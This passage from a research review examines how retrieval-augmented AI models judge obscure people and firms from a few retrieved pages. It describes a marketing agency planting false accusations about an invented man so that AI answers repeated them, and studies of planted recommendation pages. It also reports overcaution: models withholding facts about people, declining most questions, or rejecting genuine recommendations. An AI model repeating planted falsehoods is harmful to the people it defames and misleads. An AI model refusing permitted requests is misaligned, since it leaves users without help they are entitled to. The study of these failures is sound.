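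Li also asked many models about 345 computer scientists. On average, the models recognised 7 per cent of those with fewer than 100 citations and 59 per cent of those with at least 10,000. After adjusting for citations, models recognised researchers with some common East Asian name forms about half as often as those with unique names. A roofer who trades under a common surname would presumably also be harder to recognise, and anything a model did recall might be about a namesake.

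None of these scales includes anyone nearly as obscure as the roofer. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), the models still recognised nearly all the public figures in the lowest third by page views, so a result for "unpopular" names in such a sample describes moderately famous people.

### What models know about less popular entities

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they knew about an entity as short statements. They compared the lists with facts from the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these sources supported, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that the list covered. For one experiment, they divided entities into three groups by number of Wikidata statements and sampled 200 from each.

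| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

GPT-5.4 recalled much less about the least documented entities, but its statements about them were almost as reliable as those about the others. Recall looks low partly because the sources included many minor details and the automatic judge was strict, so the differences between groups are more informative than the scores themselves. Even the least documented entities had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, so recall for someone as little known as the roofer would be even lower, close to zero.

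GPT-5.4 did worst on people out of ten subject areas, recalling 13.5 per cent of the facts about them, compared with 27 per cent for organisations. It returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it was deliberately withholding facts, perhaps because of safety training. Li found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4, which declined 85 per cent of a set of difficult questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15 per cent. A model's statement that it has no information about a person is therefore weak evidence that it learned nothing about them in training.

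Models also make the opposite error of inventing facts. When Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", GPT-5.4 described 22 of them, DeepSeek 43 and Llama 91. A model's apparent knowledge of an obscure firm may therefore be invented, and the model could use it to fill gaps in the retrieved pages.

### The invented Fred Brazeal

The marketing agency Reboot Online tried to give a fictional man a bad reputation. Its search director, Sissons, describes the test in *Negative GEO experiment*, which is undated. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, which means influencing what AI systems say. The agency chose the name Fred Brazeal, checked that Google and several models returned nothing substantive about him, and shortlisted ten established websites that other sites appeared to trust. It then published false profiles on a few third-party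 sites, accusing him of manipulative marketing and mentioning legal action and a whistleblower.

A tracking tool sent the same questions about him to 11 models several times a day. After several weeks, Perplexity and ChatGPT had begun to cite the pages. Perplexity used cautious phrases such as "is reported as" but included the accusations in its profile of him. ChatGPT repeated the claims but questioned the sites' credibility and stressed that no reliable outlet corroborated the claims. The other models never mentioned him.

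We can learn little from the other models' silence about how they judge accusations, because they may never have retrieved the pages. Only the two systems that found the profiles had to judge the accusations, and they responded differently.

Sissons gives few figures on, for example, how many answers contained the accusations or how often ChatGPT added its warning. The agency also sells press coverage and other services to make brands more visible in AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in finding that authoritative coverage matters. The experiment didn't test a favourable profile, so it can't show whether ChatGPT distrusted accusations in particular or anything on those sites. Nor can it show how much Brazeal's obscurity contributed, because it didn't test a well-known name. It does show that false claims on web pages about an unknown person can appear in the answers of widely used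 AI systems.

ChatGPT's reasoning made more sense for Brazeal than it would for the roofer. Legal action and a whistleblower might well have attracted reporters, so the lack of press coverage was evidence against the story. Reporters rarely cover a small roofer, whether or not it is honest. A model that dismissed every accusation without mainstream coverage would also dismiss nearly all true accusations against firms this small.

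### Is dependence on the text a fault?

Developers add retrieval to a model so that it will use the text for things it doesn't know. The test by Pengpun and colleagues suggests that this helps. Access to Wikipedia raised the accuracy of their best reasoning model by 3.8 percentage points over the whole test, and by 18.8 points for the entities with articles in the fewest languages.

Under Bayes' rule, an ideal reasoner would also change its mind more about an unfamiliar firm, so high susceptibility to retrieved text is not an error in itself. A complaint that raises an unfamiliar roofer's probability of fraud from 2 to 17 per cent would raise it only from 0.1 to 1 per cent for a chain that the model knows has a long good record.

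Relying heavily on retrieved text is defensible when the text is representative of what there is to know. In the Wikipedia test, every entity had an article and each question had one right answer, so a single accurate page was enough. Reviews from a random sample of the roofer's customers should also strongly influence a model's judgment. Two complaints from people with a reason to write should influence it less, and a model that treats them like a random sample gives the homeowner a biased judgment.

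Ignoring the complaints would be no better, since they may be a true warning. The model has to weigh them using what it learned in training about the trade and about who writes complaints. Some instructions forbid using that knowledge. One of Jeripity Venkata's prompts required the models to answer only from the document, without any prior knowledge. That rule is sensible for looking up a film's director, but a model that applied it to the roofer would have to disregard the base rate.

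## How the mix of retrieved documents changes a model's conclusion

Two homeowners who ask about the same roofer could get different answers just because their searches returned different pages. Several experiments have measured how closely a model's conclusion follows the mix of documents it reads. Most used public controversies or questions with a known answer, because researchers can then control what the search finds and check the result.

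### Adding true documents on one side

Yang and colleagues tested models on 210 questions about 42 contested topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control over the counter. They started with 738 human-written arguments for the propositions and 740 against. They then added two to seven documents per topic, all supporting the proposition in one version and all opposing it in another. A language model wrote the additions from genuine arguments. Two people reviewed 252 of the 588 additions and concluded that the sources backed every verifiable claim.

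For each question, a retriever supplied the five best-matching documents, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an answer of three to five sentences. Another model, GPT-5 mini, labelled each answer $a_q$ as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). The stance score is the average of these labels:

$$s = \frac{1}{|Q'|}\sum_{q \in Q'} v(a_q)$$

Here $v(a_q)$ is the label, and $Q'$ is the set of questions that got a usable answer, which excludes refusals. If five of ten answers support the proposition, three are neutral and two oppose it, the score is +0.3. The table shows the scores by the additions' average share of a topic's arguments.

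| Share added | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

With nothing added, the score was +0.043, so the answers were almost balanced. Every increase in the share moved the answers further towards the added side, and all eight scores differed from zero by more than the margin of error. Four models from other developers also moved towards the added side at the highest share. Their scores ranged from +0.32 to +0.50 with supporting documents and from −0.10 to −0.42 with opposing ones.

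The shares make the models look more sensitive than they were. The 18.9 per cent is a share of all the arguments for and against in the collection on a topic, but the model read only five documents. At that level, an average of 1.7 of the five were added documents in the supporting version and 1.4 in the opposing version, so roughly a third of what the model read had changed.

The prompt also required the model to answer directly from the documents and did not allow it to refuse or to say that the documents were insufficient. A model helping a homeowner can normally say that it found only complaints, so the mix of documents might change its conclusion less than it did in this experiment.

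### A quota for each side

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy that changes which documents the model reads. A small classifier labels the top 20 retrieved documents as supporting, opposing or neutral, and a program fills a quota of the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. The researchers also warn the model that the documents may be unbalanced and instruct it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. To see which part mattered, they tested the quota and the instruction separately on Opus at the two highest shares.

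| Documents added | Share | No remedy | Instruction only | Quota only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Supporting | 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing | 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Opposing | 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the effect came from the quota, since an instruction can't add arguments that the five documents leave out. The instruction had even less effect against opposing documents than against supporting ones. The study doesn't explain this difference, which could be due to chance, but it is a reason to doubt that telling a model to be fair will protect the roofer.

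Choosing varied documents is not enough either, because documents about different problems can all be negative. Yang and colleagues compared the quota with a standard method that favours relevant documents unlike those already chosen. With opposing documents added, this method selected almost as many of them as the quota did (0.90 per question against 0.99), but the score stayed at −0.15, compared with +0.04 under the quota.

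The full remedy, quota and instruction together, also brought the four other models close to zero at the highest share.

| Model | Supporting added, no remedy | Supporting added, full remedy | Opposing added, no remedy | Opposing added, full remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.370 | +0.063 | −0.424 | −0.034 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | +0.045 | −0.095 | +0.019 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 | +0.053 | −0.353 | −0.005 |
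| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | +0.058 | −0.314 | +0.043 |

### When there is nothing to fill the quota

The quota works only if both sides have published something. When the top 20 documents contain too few from one side, the program searches further down the ranking, as far as the 50th. If it still can't find enough, it ignores the quota and fills the empty places with the highest-ranked documents left, regardless of side.

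The program would look for two favourable pages about the roofer, find none, and give the model the same two complaints and directory entry as before. If another firm had ten complaints, one directory entry and no praise, the program would take two complaints and the directory entry, then fill the last two places with more complaints. Four of the model's five documents would then be complaints, although the quota was supposed to limit them to two.

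The experiment never tested this situation. The program failed to fill the quota in 10 of 420 cases, and each time the missing document was neutral. In one of them, about birth control, the model read three supporting documents and two opposing ones and still concluded in favour.

The quota can also fail when the classifier mislabels documents. It labelled about nine in ten of the added documents correctly, and most of its errors confused one side with the other. For a question about electronic voting machines, two documents defended the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier labelled both as opposing the machines because of their harsh language, so the model received four documents in favour and none against. A review that praises the roofer by describing how badly the customer's previous roofer treated her could cause the same error.

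If there is nothing favourable to retrieve, the model can still say that the evidence is too thin for a verdict. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Evidence to Judgment* on 736 questions, including 128 whose documents could not support an answer. They scored the decision to decline using F1, which reaches 1 only if a model declines whenever it should and never otherwise. Four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters scored at most 0.43. After training to write down a judgment of each document before answering, all four scored at least 0.83.

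These are old, fairly small models, and newer ones may well do better without special training. The roofer's case is also harder to recognise, because the two complaints are relevant and clear, and a model can easily write an answer they appear to support.

### More pages behind the wrong answer

*Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (Hsia, Lipton and Singh, 2026) studies questions that, unlike those on contested topics, have a correct answer, but also have a tempting alternative that would be right for a slightly different question. For example, if someone asks who played Glinda in the original Broadway production of *Wicked*, the answer is Kristin Chenoweth, but web pages now more often mention Ariana Grande, who played the role in the film.

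They built sets of passages from web search results and varied only the ratio of passages supporting the correct answer to passages supporting the alternative. The question, the candidate answers and the neutral passages stayed the same. The ratio ranged from 4:1 to 1:4 for most questions, but only from 2:1 to 1:2 for questions whose answer depends on the date, because too few cases were available at the extremes. The table shows how often Qwen3-30B chose the wrong alternative at each end of the range.

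| Method | Alternatives written by people (4:1, then 1:4) | Alternatives taken from the pages (4:1, then 1:4) | Answers that depend on the date (2:1, then 1:2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 9.9%, then 26.7% | 10.4%, then 33.3% | 18.1%, then 32.5% |
| Version of the model trained to reason | 3.6%, then 17.3% | 2.1%, then 20.1% | 9.2%, then 20.3% |
| Separate check of each requirement | 8.1%, then 16.0% | 9.0%, then 19.5% | 17.3%, then 23.8% |

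Hsia and colleagues tested five methods on the three sets of questions, and the wrong choice became 1.4 to 9.7 times as common in all 15 combinations, though errors rose at every step in only 9 of them. The increase was largest for the reasoning model, mostly because it made so few errors to begin with. The amount of supporting text also varied with the ratio, but the effect remained after a statistical adjustment for this.

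The model still usually gave the correct answer, even when the passages were four to one against it, and chose the wrong alternative at most 35 per cent of the time. The number of passages on each side influenced its answer but evidently wasn't the only factor.

The misleading passages in this experiment were accurate but about something else. Complaints about another firm with the roofer's name would mislead a model in the same way. The third method in the table was designed for such cases. The model lists what the question requires, then checks every candidate answer against each requirement before choosing one. A model using this method on the roofer could check whether each complaint concerns a firm with the right name, town and trade before counting it.

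Hsia and colleagues also tested this method on ordinary search results in which the wrong alternative appeared on more pages than the correct answer. On the questions with human-written alternatives, it raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 86.4 to 93.5 per cent. The reasoning version of the model improved only from 94.6 to 95.6 per cent, a gain too small to be reliable. Models that reason at length may already do much of this checking without being told to.

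The correct answer always had some support in this experiment, so no set of passages was completely one-sided. The roofer has two complaints against him and nothing in his favour, a ratio outside the range the experiment tested.

### One document, then a second

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that extreme, because models answered health questions after reading a single document that was either right or wrong. The study used 22 questions about Covid-19 treatments and 27 about other remedies, such as zinc supplements in pregnancy. Expert assessors had already judged which documents agreed with the medical consensus ("helpful") and which contradicted it ("harmful"). The study also used false documents that a language model had written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. The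 table shows how often the models' answers matched the consensus when the question was worded neutrally.

| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, other remedies | GPT-5, other remedies | GPT-4.1, Covid-19 | GPT-5, Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| One helpful | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| One harmful | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| One false, written by AI | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

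The models answered most questions correctly without any document. Adding one harmful page overturned many of those answers, and one false page written for the purpose overturned nearly all the answers about ordinary remedies.

Adding a document with the correct answer partly offset the effect of a false one. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 answered questions about ordinary remedies whose wording already leaned towards the truth. It was right only 1.7 per cent of the time when given just an AI-written false document, but between 39 and 45 per cent of the time when a helpful document was added. A single favourable page could therefore matter a great deal to a firm that has only complaints, though it wouldn't necessarily cancel them out.

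Amirshahi and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 sets of ten passages. When eight were helpful and two were harmful or false, it was almost always right. When eight were AI-written falsehoods and two were helpful, it was right about 4 per cent of the time on ordinary remedies and 25 per cent on Covid-19, again with wording that leaned towards the truth. Accuracy was thus much lower with two helpful passages and eight false ones than with one of each. The majority always came first in these sets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of numbers from any effect of position.

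False pages about Covid-19 misled the models much less than false pages about ordinary remedies did. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models especially hard against misinformation about the pandemic. The models may also have seen more text about Covid-19 in training, in which case this is another example of prior knowledge protecting a model from a misleading page. The documents themselves may also explain the difference, because the Covid-19 pages came from news sites and the others from a general collection of web pages.

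The wording of the question also mattered. Without a document, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 88.9 per cent of the questions on ordinary remedies when the wording was neutral, but only 66.7 per cent when the question assumed the wrong answer. With one harmful document, those figures fell to 37.7 and 32.6 per cent. A homeowner who writes "I've heard these people are crooks" may therefore push the model toward that conclusion even if the search returns the same three pages.

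### The order of the pages

Amirshahi and colleagues also reversed the order of the paired documents. They conclude that order made little difference, and the margins of error mostly overlap. But in the three comparisons they report in detail, GPT-4.1 did somewhat better when the helpful document came second, scoring 45 per cent rather than 39, 49 rather than 41, and 77 rather than 68. Whatever the model reads last may have a small advantage.

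In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) put misleading pages at the top, middle or bottom of a list of about ten search results. Gemini 3 Flash was about equally likely to accept the pages' claims in all three positions. For a set as short as the roofer's, the order of the pages probably matters much less than their content.

### Who published the page

The source name attached to a page may also influence a model. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models on pairs of texts with the same content but different source labels. Most of the larger models consistently preferred some sources, while the smallest had weak preferences or none.

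The next experiment used real news about 3,855 events. For each event, a model chose between three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Many models were more likely to choose a right-leaning article when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce their preference for some outlets, and sometimes strengthened it.

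Giving weight to the source is often reasonable, since a careful publisher makes fewer mistakes. Some of the models' preferences also fitted the subject. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when its name was on a paper about health, and 19 per cent of the time when it was on one about computer vision. Other preferences depended on superficial differences. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time under its full name, but only 53 per cent of the time under its X account name.

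A small complaints site or parish newsletter presumably lacks a national newspaper's reputation with a model, so the model may give less weight to the roofer's critics and to the neighbour who defends him on a village website. If a well-known outlet repeated one of the complaints, the model might give it more weight even if the outlet's reporters had checked nothing.

Khan and colleagues also looked at sellers on Amazon. Most are not widely known, so the models had to rely on what the page showed. Some gave more weight to price, others to ratings and positive feedback. Instructions worked much better here. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 70 per cent of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48 per cent. It may be easier to point a model towards a specific feature than to make it ignore a preference. If so, "check whether each complaint gives a date and describes the job" would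 be a better instruction for judging the roofer than "don't be biased". Nobody in these studies tested that, and the 12 models were fairly small ones that developers have since replaced.

### When several sources agree

Chen and colleagues measured how often search-enabled models repeat a misleading recommendation. They ran 13 models on 308 cases each, covering health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each model, 264 of the cases included planted pages promoting a particular product or service. In these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the promoted product or service, and GPT-5.4 mini did so 0.8 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash recommended it most often, at 31.4 per cent. The average across the 13 models was 13.4 per cent.

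Agreement between sources strongly affected Gemini 3 Flash. In one set-up, it accepted the recommendation 39 per cent of the time when one source made it, 55 per cent when two different sources did, and 77 per cent when three did. In another set-up, repeating the same source up to three times had almost no effect. Metales and colleagues had similarly found that Gemini 2.5 Pro believed a false claim more often when it came in three different wordings. Two complaints about the roofer under different names would probably influence a model more than one complaint posted twice, even if the same person wrote both.

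The models that resisted best did so in different ways. Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the pages looked coordinated and answered from the remaining results. The GPT models searched little, so Chen and colleagues suspect they relied on what they had learned in training. That would not help them judge an unknown roofer.

A smaller test, on add-ons for the AI agent program OpenClaw, shows the weaknesses of both strategies. When three planted sources recommended an invented add-on, GPT-5.4 mini accepted it in all ten cases, despite its excellent result in the main test, while Sonnet 4.6 never did. When the search results were genuine, GPT-5.4 mini gave a sensible answer every time, but Sonnet 4.6 still rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases. A model with that tendency might also dismiss the few genuine recommendations that a small firm has.

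### Does negative material count for more?

Psychologists have long reported that people tend to give bad information more weight than good. If language models do the same, they will judge the roofer more harshly than one would expect from the number of complaints.

*WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026) reports a small pilot in which models read original detective stories. In the second story, the models could select up to 20 of 134 sentences as key clues, and then had to say which of nine characters had taken part in the killing. Eight models each did this five times, and 37 of the 40 runs gave usable answers. One sentence cast suspicion on a character, and a sentence next to it suggested that the character was innocent. The models selected the incriminating sentence in 25 runs and the exculpatory one in none. In 31 runs they accused the same wrong set of characters.

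Several things besides a bias towards the negative could explain this. The task was to find the people involved in a crime, so incriminating sentences were the obvious choice. The writers had also made suspicious details conspicuous and those suggesting innocence easy to miss, as detective writers do. The count comes from one pair of sentences in one story, and the 37 runs are repeated attempts by the same eight models. Zou and Xu draw no conclusion about how models work in general.

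The pilot still describes a plausible danger for the roofer. A complaint that he kept a deposit is conspicuous, but a model could easily miss a remark further down the page that he returned the money after a tile delivery was delayed, especially since a model asked whether the firm is a scam looks for signs of one.

The experiment by Yang and colleagues allows a better comparison because it used similar numbers of supporting and opposing documents. Opposing documents did not generally have the larger effect. Opus's scores were further from zero with supporting documents than with opposing ones at three of the four shares, and so were the scores of three of the other four models at the highest share.

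Allowing for Opus's starting score of +0.043 changes the comparison slightly. Measured from there, the shifts at the highest share were +0.33 with supporting documents and −0.37 with opposing ones, and the opposing shift was also a little larger at the other three shares. Opus also read fewer of the added opposing documents (1.4 per question, compared with 1.7 supporting ones), so the shift per added document it read was about 0.26 for opposing documents and 0.19 for supporting ones. These differences are small compared with the margins of error, so they are at most a hint that opposing documents have more effect. The study gives no starting scores for the other four models, so the same calculation can't be done for them.

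Arguments against a policy, such as the use of electronic voting machines, also differ from accusations against a person or firm. A model could treat arguments for and against a policy evenly and still react more strongly to an accusation of fraud.

Neither the health study nor Chen and colleagues' test settles whether models have a negativity bias. In the health study, one harmful document lowered accuracy far more than one helpful document raised it, but "harmful" there means false, and a false document may praise a useless remedy. The models also started out near 90 per cent accuracy, so they had much more room to get worse than to improve. In their test, Chen and colleagues planted only favourable pages.

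It is also hard to match negative and positive material for strength. Under Bayes' rule, a complaint that multiplies the odds of fraud by 10 is as strong as praise that divides them by 10, but two pages of the same length and tone can differ greatly in strength. The fraud complaint in the earlier example multiplied the odds by 10. If the same search finds praise for 60 per cent of honest roofers and 50 per cent of fraudulent ones, praise divides the odds by only 1.2. A model would then be right to react much more strongly to the complaint than to the praise. A fair test of negativity bias would have to control for how informative each page is, as well as how many pages there are on each side.

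### From public controversies to an unknown roofer

Applying these results to little-known people and firms is an inference, since the experiments mostly concerned contested issues or questions with a known answer. The direction of the effect probably carries over, because it appeared with policy arguments, trivia, medical advice and product recommendations, in models from many developers. The effect may well be larger for the roofer, because the model has no prior knowledge of him to offset the retrieved pages. With only three pages, adding or removing one also changes the mix far more than it would for a public controversy.

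Other differences suggest that the homeowner's model would follow the documents less closely than the models Yang and colleagues tested. It may answer that it can't tell, which their prompt didn't allow. Developers may also have trained it to be careful with accusations against named people, as ChatGPT was in its answers about Fred Brazeal, an invented person. And following the documents is more reasonable on a contested issue, where much of what the user wants is a summary of the arguments, than on whether a particular man stole a deposit.

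The size of the effect can't be applied to the roofer. A stance score of −0.33 means that opposing answers outnumbered supporting ones by 33 for every 100 questions. It doesn't mean that two complaints make a model 33 points more likely to call the roofer dishonest, or raise its estimate of fraud by that amount. A model could also become more or less sure of its verdict without changing it, and a count of supporting and opposing answers would miss that.

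## Confidence, incomplete evidence and how to state uncertainty

A model could summarize the same three pages as "this firm appears to be a scam" or "two pages accuse this firm of keeping a deposit". A homeowner will be much surer that the firm is dishonest after reading the first answer. How sure she should be depends partly on whether the pages support that conclusion or contradict it, and partly on how much evidence they provide.

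### Balance and weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the argument for it in *The Weight of Arguments* (2012 online edition), a chapter of a book he published in 1921. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on how much relevant knowledge there is compared with relevant ignorance. New evidence can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. Keynes admitted he was unsure how much importance to attach to the idea.

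Suppose a small roofer has two online reviews, both complaints, and a national chain has 200 reviews, of which 150 are complaints. Someone who starts out treating every complaint rate as equally likely (a uniform prior) should estimate the rate from $k$ complaints in $n$ reviews as

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This gives an estimate of 75 per cent for the roofer and just under 75 per cent for the chain, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 29 to 99 per cent for the roofer and from about 69 to 80 per cent for the chain. One satisfied review would lower the roofer's estimate to 60 per cent and leave the chain's at about 74 per cent.

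Both intervals assume that the reviews are a random sample of customers. If unhappy customers are nine times as likely to write a review as happy ones, the chain's true complaint rate is about 25 per cent, and the narrow interval from its 200 reviews is around the wrong number. Correcting for this changes the chain's interval to roughly 20 to 31 per cent and the roofer's to roughly 4 to 93 per cent. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the factor of nine is a guess, and reading more reviews wouldn't improve it.

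People tend to respond to the balance and neglect the weight. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports an experiment that he and Dale Griffin ran with 16 Stanford students. The students had to imagine spinning a coin that favours one side 3 to 2, without knowing which side. They saw various results and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the correct odds are

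$$\left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^{h-t}$$

Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters, so 3 heads in 3 spins and 10 heads in 17 both make the probability 77 per cent. The students' median answers were 85 per cent for the 3 spins and 59.5 per cent for the 17. For 19 heads in 33 spins they answered 60 per cent, but the correct answer was 88 per cent. The proportion of heads influenced them nearly six times as much as the number of spins, though the two should have counted equally.

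Tversky and Griffin concluded that people are overconfident when evidence is extreme but scanty, as when a firm has only two reviews and both are complaints. The later book chapter *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 2002) notes that weather forecasters, an exception to the usual overconfidence, find out at once whether they were right. A model that gives advice about a roofer will seldom get feedback on the quality of the roof.

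### Readers who hear only one side

*On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) tested whether people who know they have heard only one side of a dispute allow for the missing side. The researchers gave 137 students short accounts of six disputes adapted from real legal cases. In one, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for trespassing because he insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor. His side argued that the store had allowed this for three years and wanted to intimidate him. The store argued that the union contract let it confine such meetings to breaks, away from the shop floor.

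Some students, the "jurors", read the background and both sides' arguments, then voted. The rest read the background alone or with one side's arguments. Every student predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff, and gave a range meant to contain the true number 90 per cent of the time. The task made it easy to allow for the missing side, because students with partial information were repeatedly told that the jurors had read more, and the arguments added no facts to the background.

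| What the students read | Predicted votes for the plaintiff (of 20) | Width of the 90% range | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 21 points |
| Background and plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 10.5 | 22 points |
| Background and defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 10.3 | 18 points |
| Background and both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 18 points |

Students who read one side leaned towards it. Their ranges were also narrower than the jurors' by a small but reliable margin (10.4 votes against 11.1), so they were more confident with less information. Students who read only the background had the least information, but their ranges were wider than the one-sided readers'. Confidence therefore seems to have come from reading arguments that agreed with one another, as the roofer's two complaints do.

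The students who read only the defendant's arguments were as accurate as the jurors, but this was probably luck. The reported errors imply that plaintiffs won slightly under half the votes. Every other group predicted a higher share, and the defendant's arguments happened to lower their readers' predictions toward the correct one.

The bias was largest when the two sides were about equally persuasive, and small when nearly all the jurors agreed. Practice didn't reduce it. As they worked through the cases, the jurors became less confident, while the other students became more confident.

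In a later experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver the arguments as trial lawyers. Those who heard only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes, those who heard only the defendant's predicted 7.7, and those who heard both predicted 9.9. The one-sided groups again gave narrower ranges.

The last experiment tested a remedy on 149 students, who each read only one side of each case. Before making their predictions, half of them rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The predictions of students who had read opposite sides differed by 7.1 votes without this question and by 2.7 with it. On average, these students rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker, so Brenner and colleagues think the bias came mostly from failing to consider the other side, not from underrating it. Enke's participants made much the same mistake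 when they ignored the numbers hidden from them.

A homeowner could likewise ask herself how good the roofer's reply might be, but she has only a directory entry to judge from. The students had a neutral summary of the facts, which they could use to work out the missing arguments.

### How a model's confidence responds to evidence

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured the weight behind a model's estimates. They showed nine open models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a list of every toss or as a summary with the number of heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and checked how far the estimate moved. If $a$ is how strongly the final estimate still depends on the old tosses, and $S$ is how strongly it depends on the $m$ new ones, the old estimate is worth

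$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

tosses. For an ideal reasoner, $w$ would be 64 with either the list or the summary. The models treated the list as worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary as worth between 9 and 151, depending on the model. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than one with 8 billion. When the models reasoned and wrote down the counts first, the 64 tosses were worth between 58 and 67 in either form.

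This could matter for search tools that summarise pages before a model answers. The summary "Customers complain about this firm" shows that the reviews are negative but leaves out how many there are, whereas "two reviews found, both complaints" includes both facts. Including the count helps only if it is right, because the models followed the written count even when it was wrong.

Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o's confidence rose when it received half of a helpful passage. They also gave it several kinds of bad evidence. The table shows the model's average stated confidence and accuracy on science questions.

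| What GPT-4o read before answering | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.5% | 73% |
| A passage meant for another question | 86.1% | 70% |
| A passage with every sentence changed to conflict with the truth | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| The correct passage plus conflicting versions of half its sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| A guess or vague memory that led to the right answer | 90.2% | 88% |

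An irrelevant passage lowered both confidence and accuracy, although it should leave confidence unchanged. With a conflicting passage, GPT-4o was wrong about a third of the time, yet its confidence still averaged 87.5 per cent. In a separate test, naming a reputable source instead of an anonymous post made GPT-4o more confident but not more accurate.

A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent are right. Researchers often sort answers into bands by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The result is the expected calibration error:

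$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in band $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. A model that was always 90 per cent confident and right half the time would score 0.4.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured this for four small open models that answered questions using three retrieved Wikipedia passages. The errors, averaged over four sets of questions, ranged from 0.41 to 0.58. In further tests on two of the models, adding two false passages to a correct one left confidence about the same but made it a much worse guide to accuracy. Adding two unhelpful passages raised confidence, even when they had nothing to do with the question. The roofer's directory entry could similarly make the case against him look better supported to such a model, even though it contains no information about his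 honesty.

Liu and colleagues trained models to rely on their own knowledge when passages conflict or none of them helps. This improved calibration on general knowledge questions, but it wouldn't help with the roofer. Calibration is also hard to check for questions like the homeowner's, because researchers would need to know which of many obscure firms were dishonest.

### Knowing when the pages are not enough

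A model can also abstain, or decline to give a verdict, because the evidence is insufficient. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of documents sufficient for a question if they support some plausible answer. The answer need not be true, because a system has to apply the definition without knowing the truth. An AI judge using this definition matched human labels for 93 per cent of 115 difficult examples.

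This definition is awkward for one-sided evidence, because removing the only favourable page could make the evidence seem sufficient. Two complaints that call the roofer a fraud contain a plausible answer to "Is this firm a fraud?", so a judge might well call them sufficient. If the search had also returned a page praising the firm, the judge could call the set insufficient, because Joren and colleagues count contradictory information as insufficient unless something in it settles the matter.

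They also found that retrieval made models less likely to abstain. When given documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84 to 52 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100 to 19 per cent, and GPT-4o's only from 34 to 31 per cent. Much of this drop is to be expected, since the documents often contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

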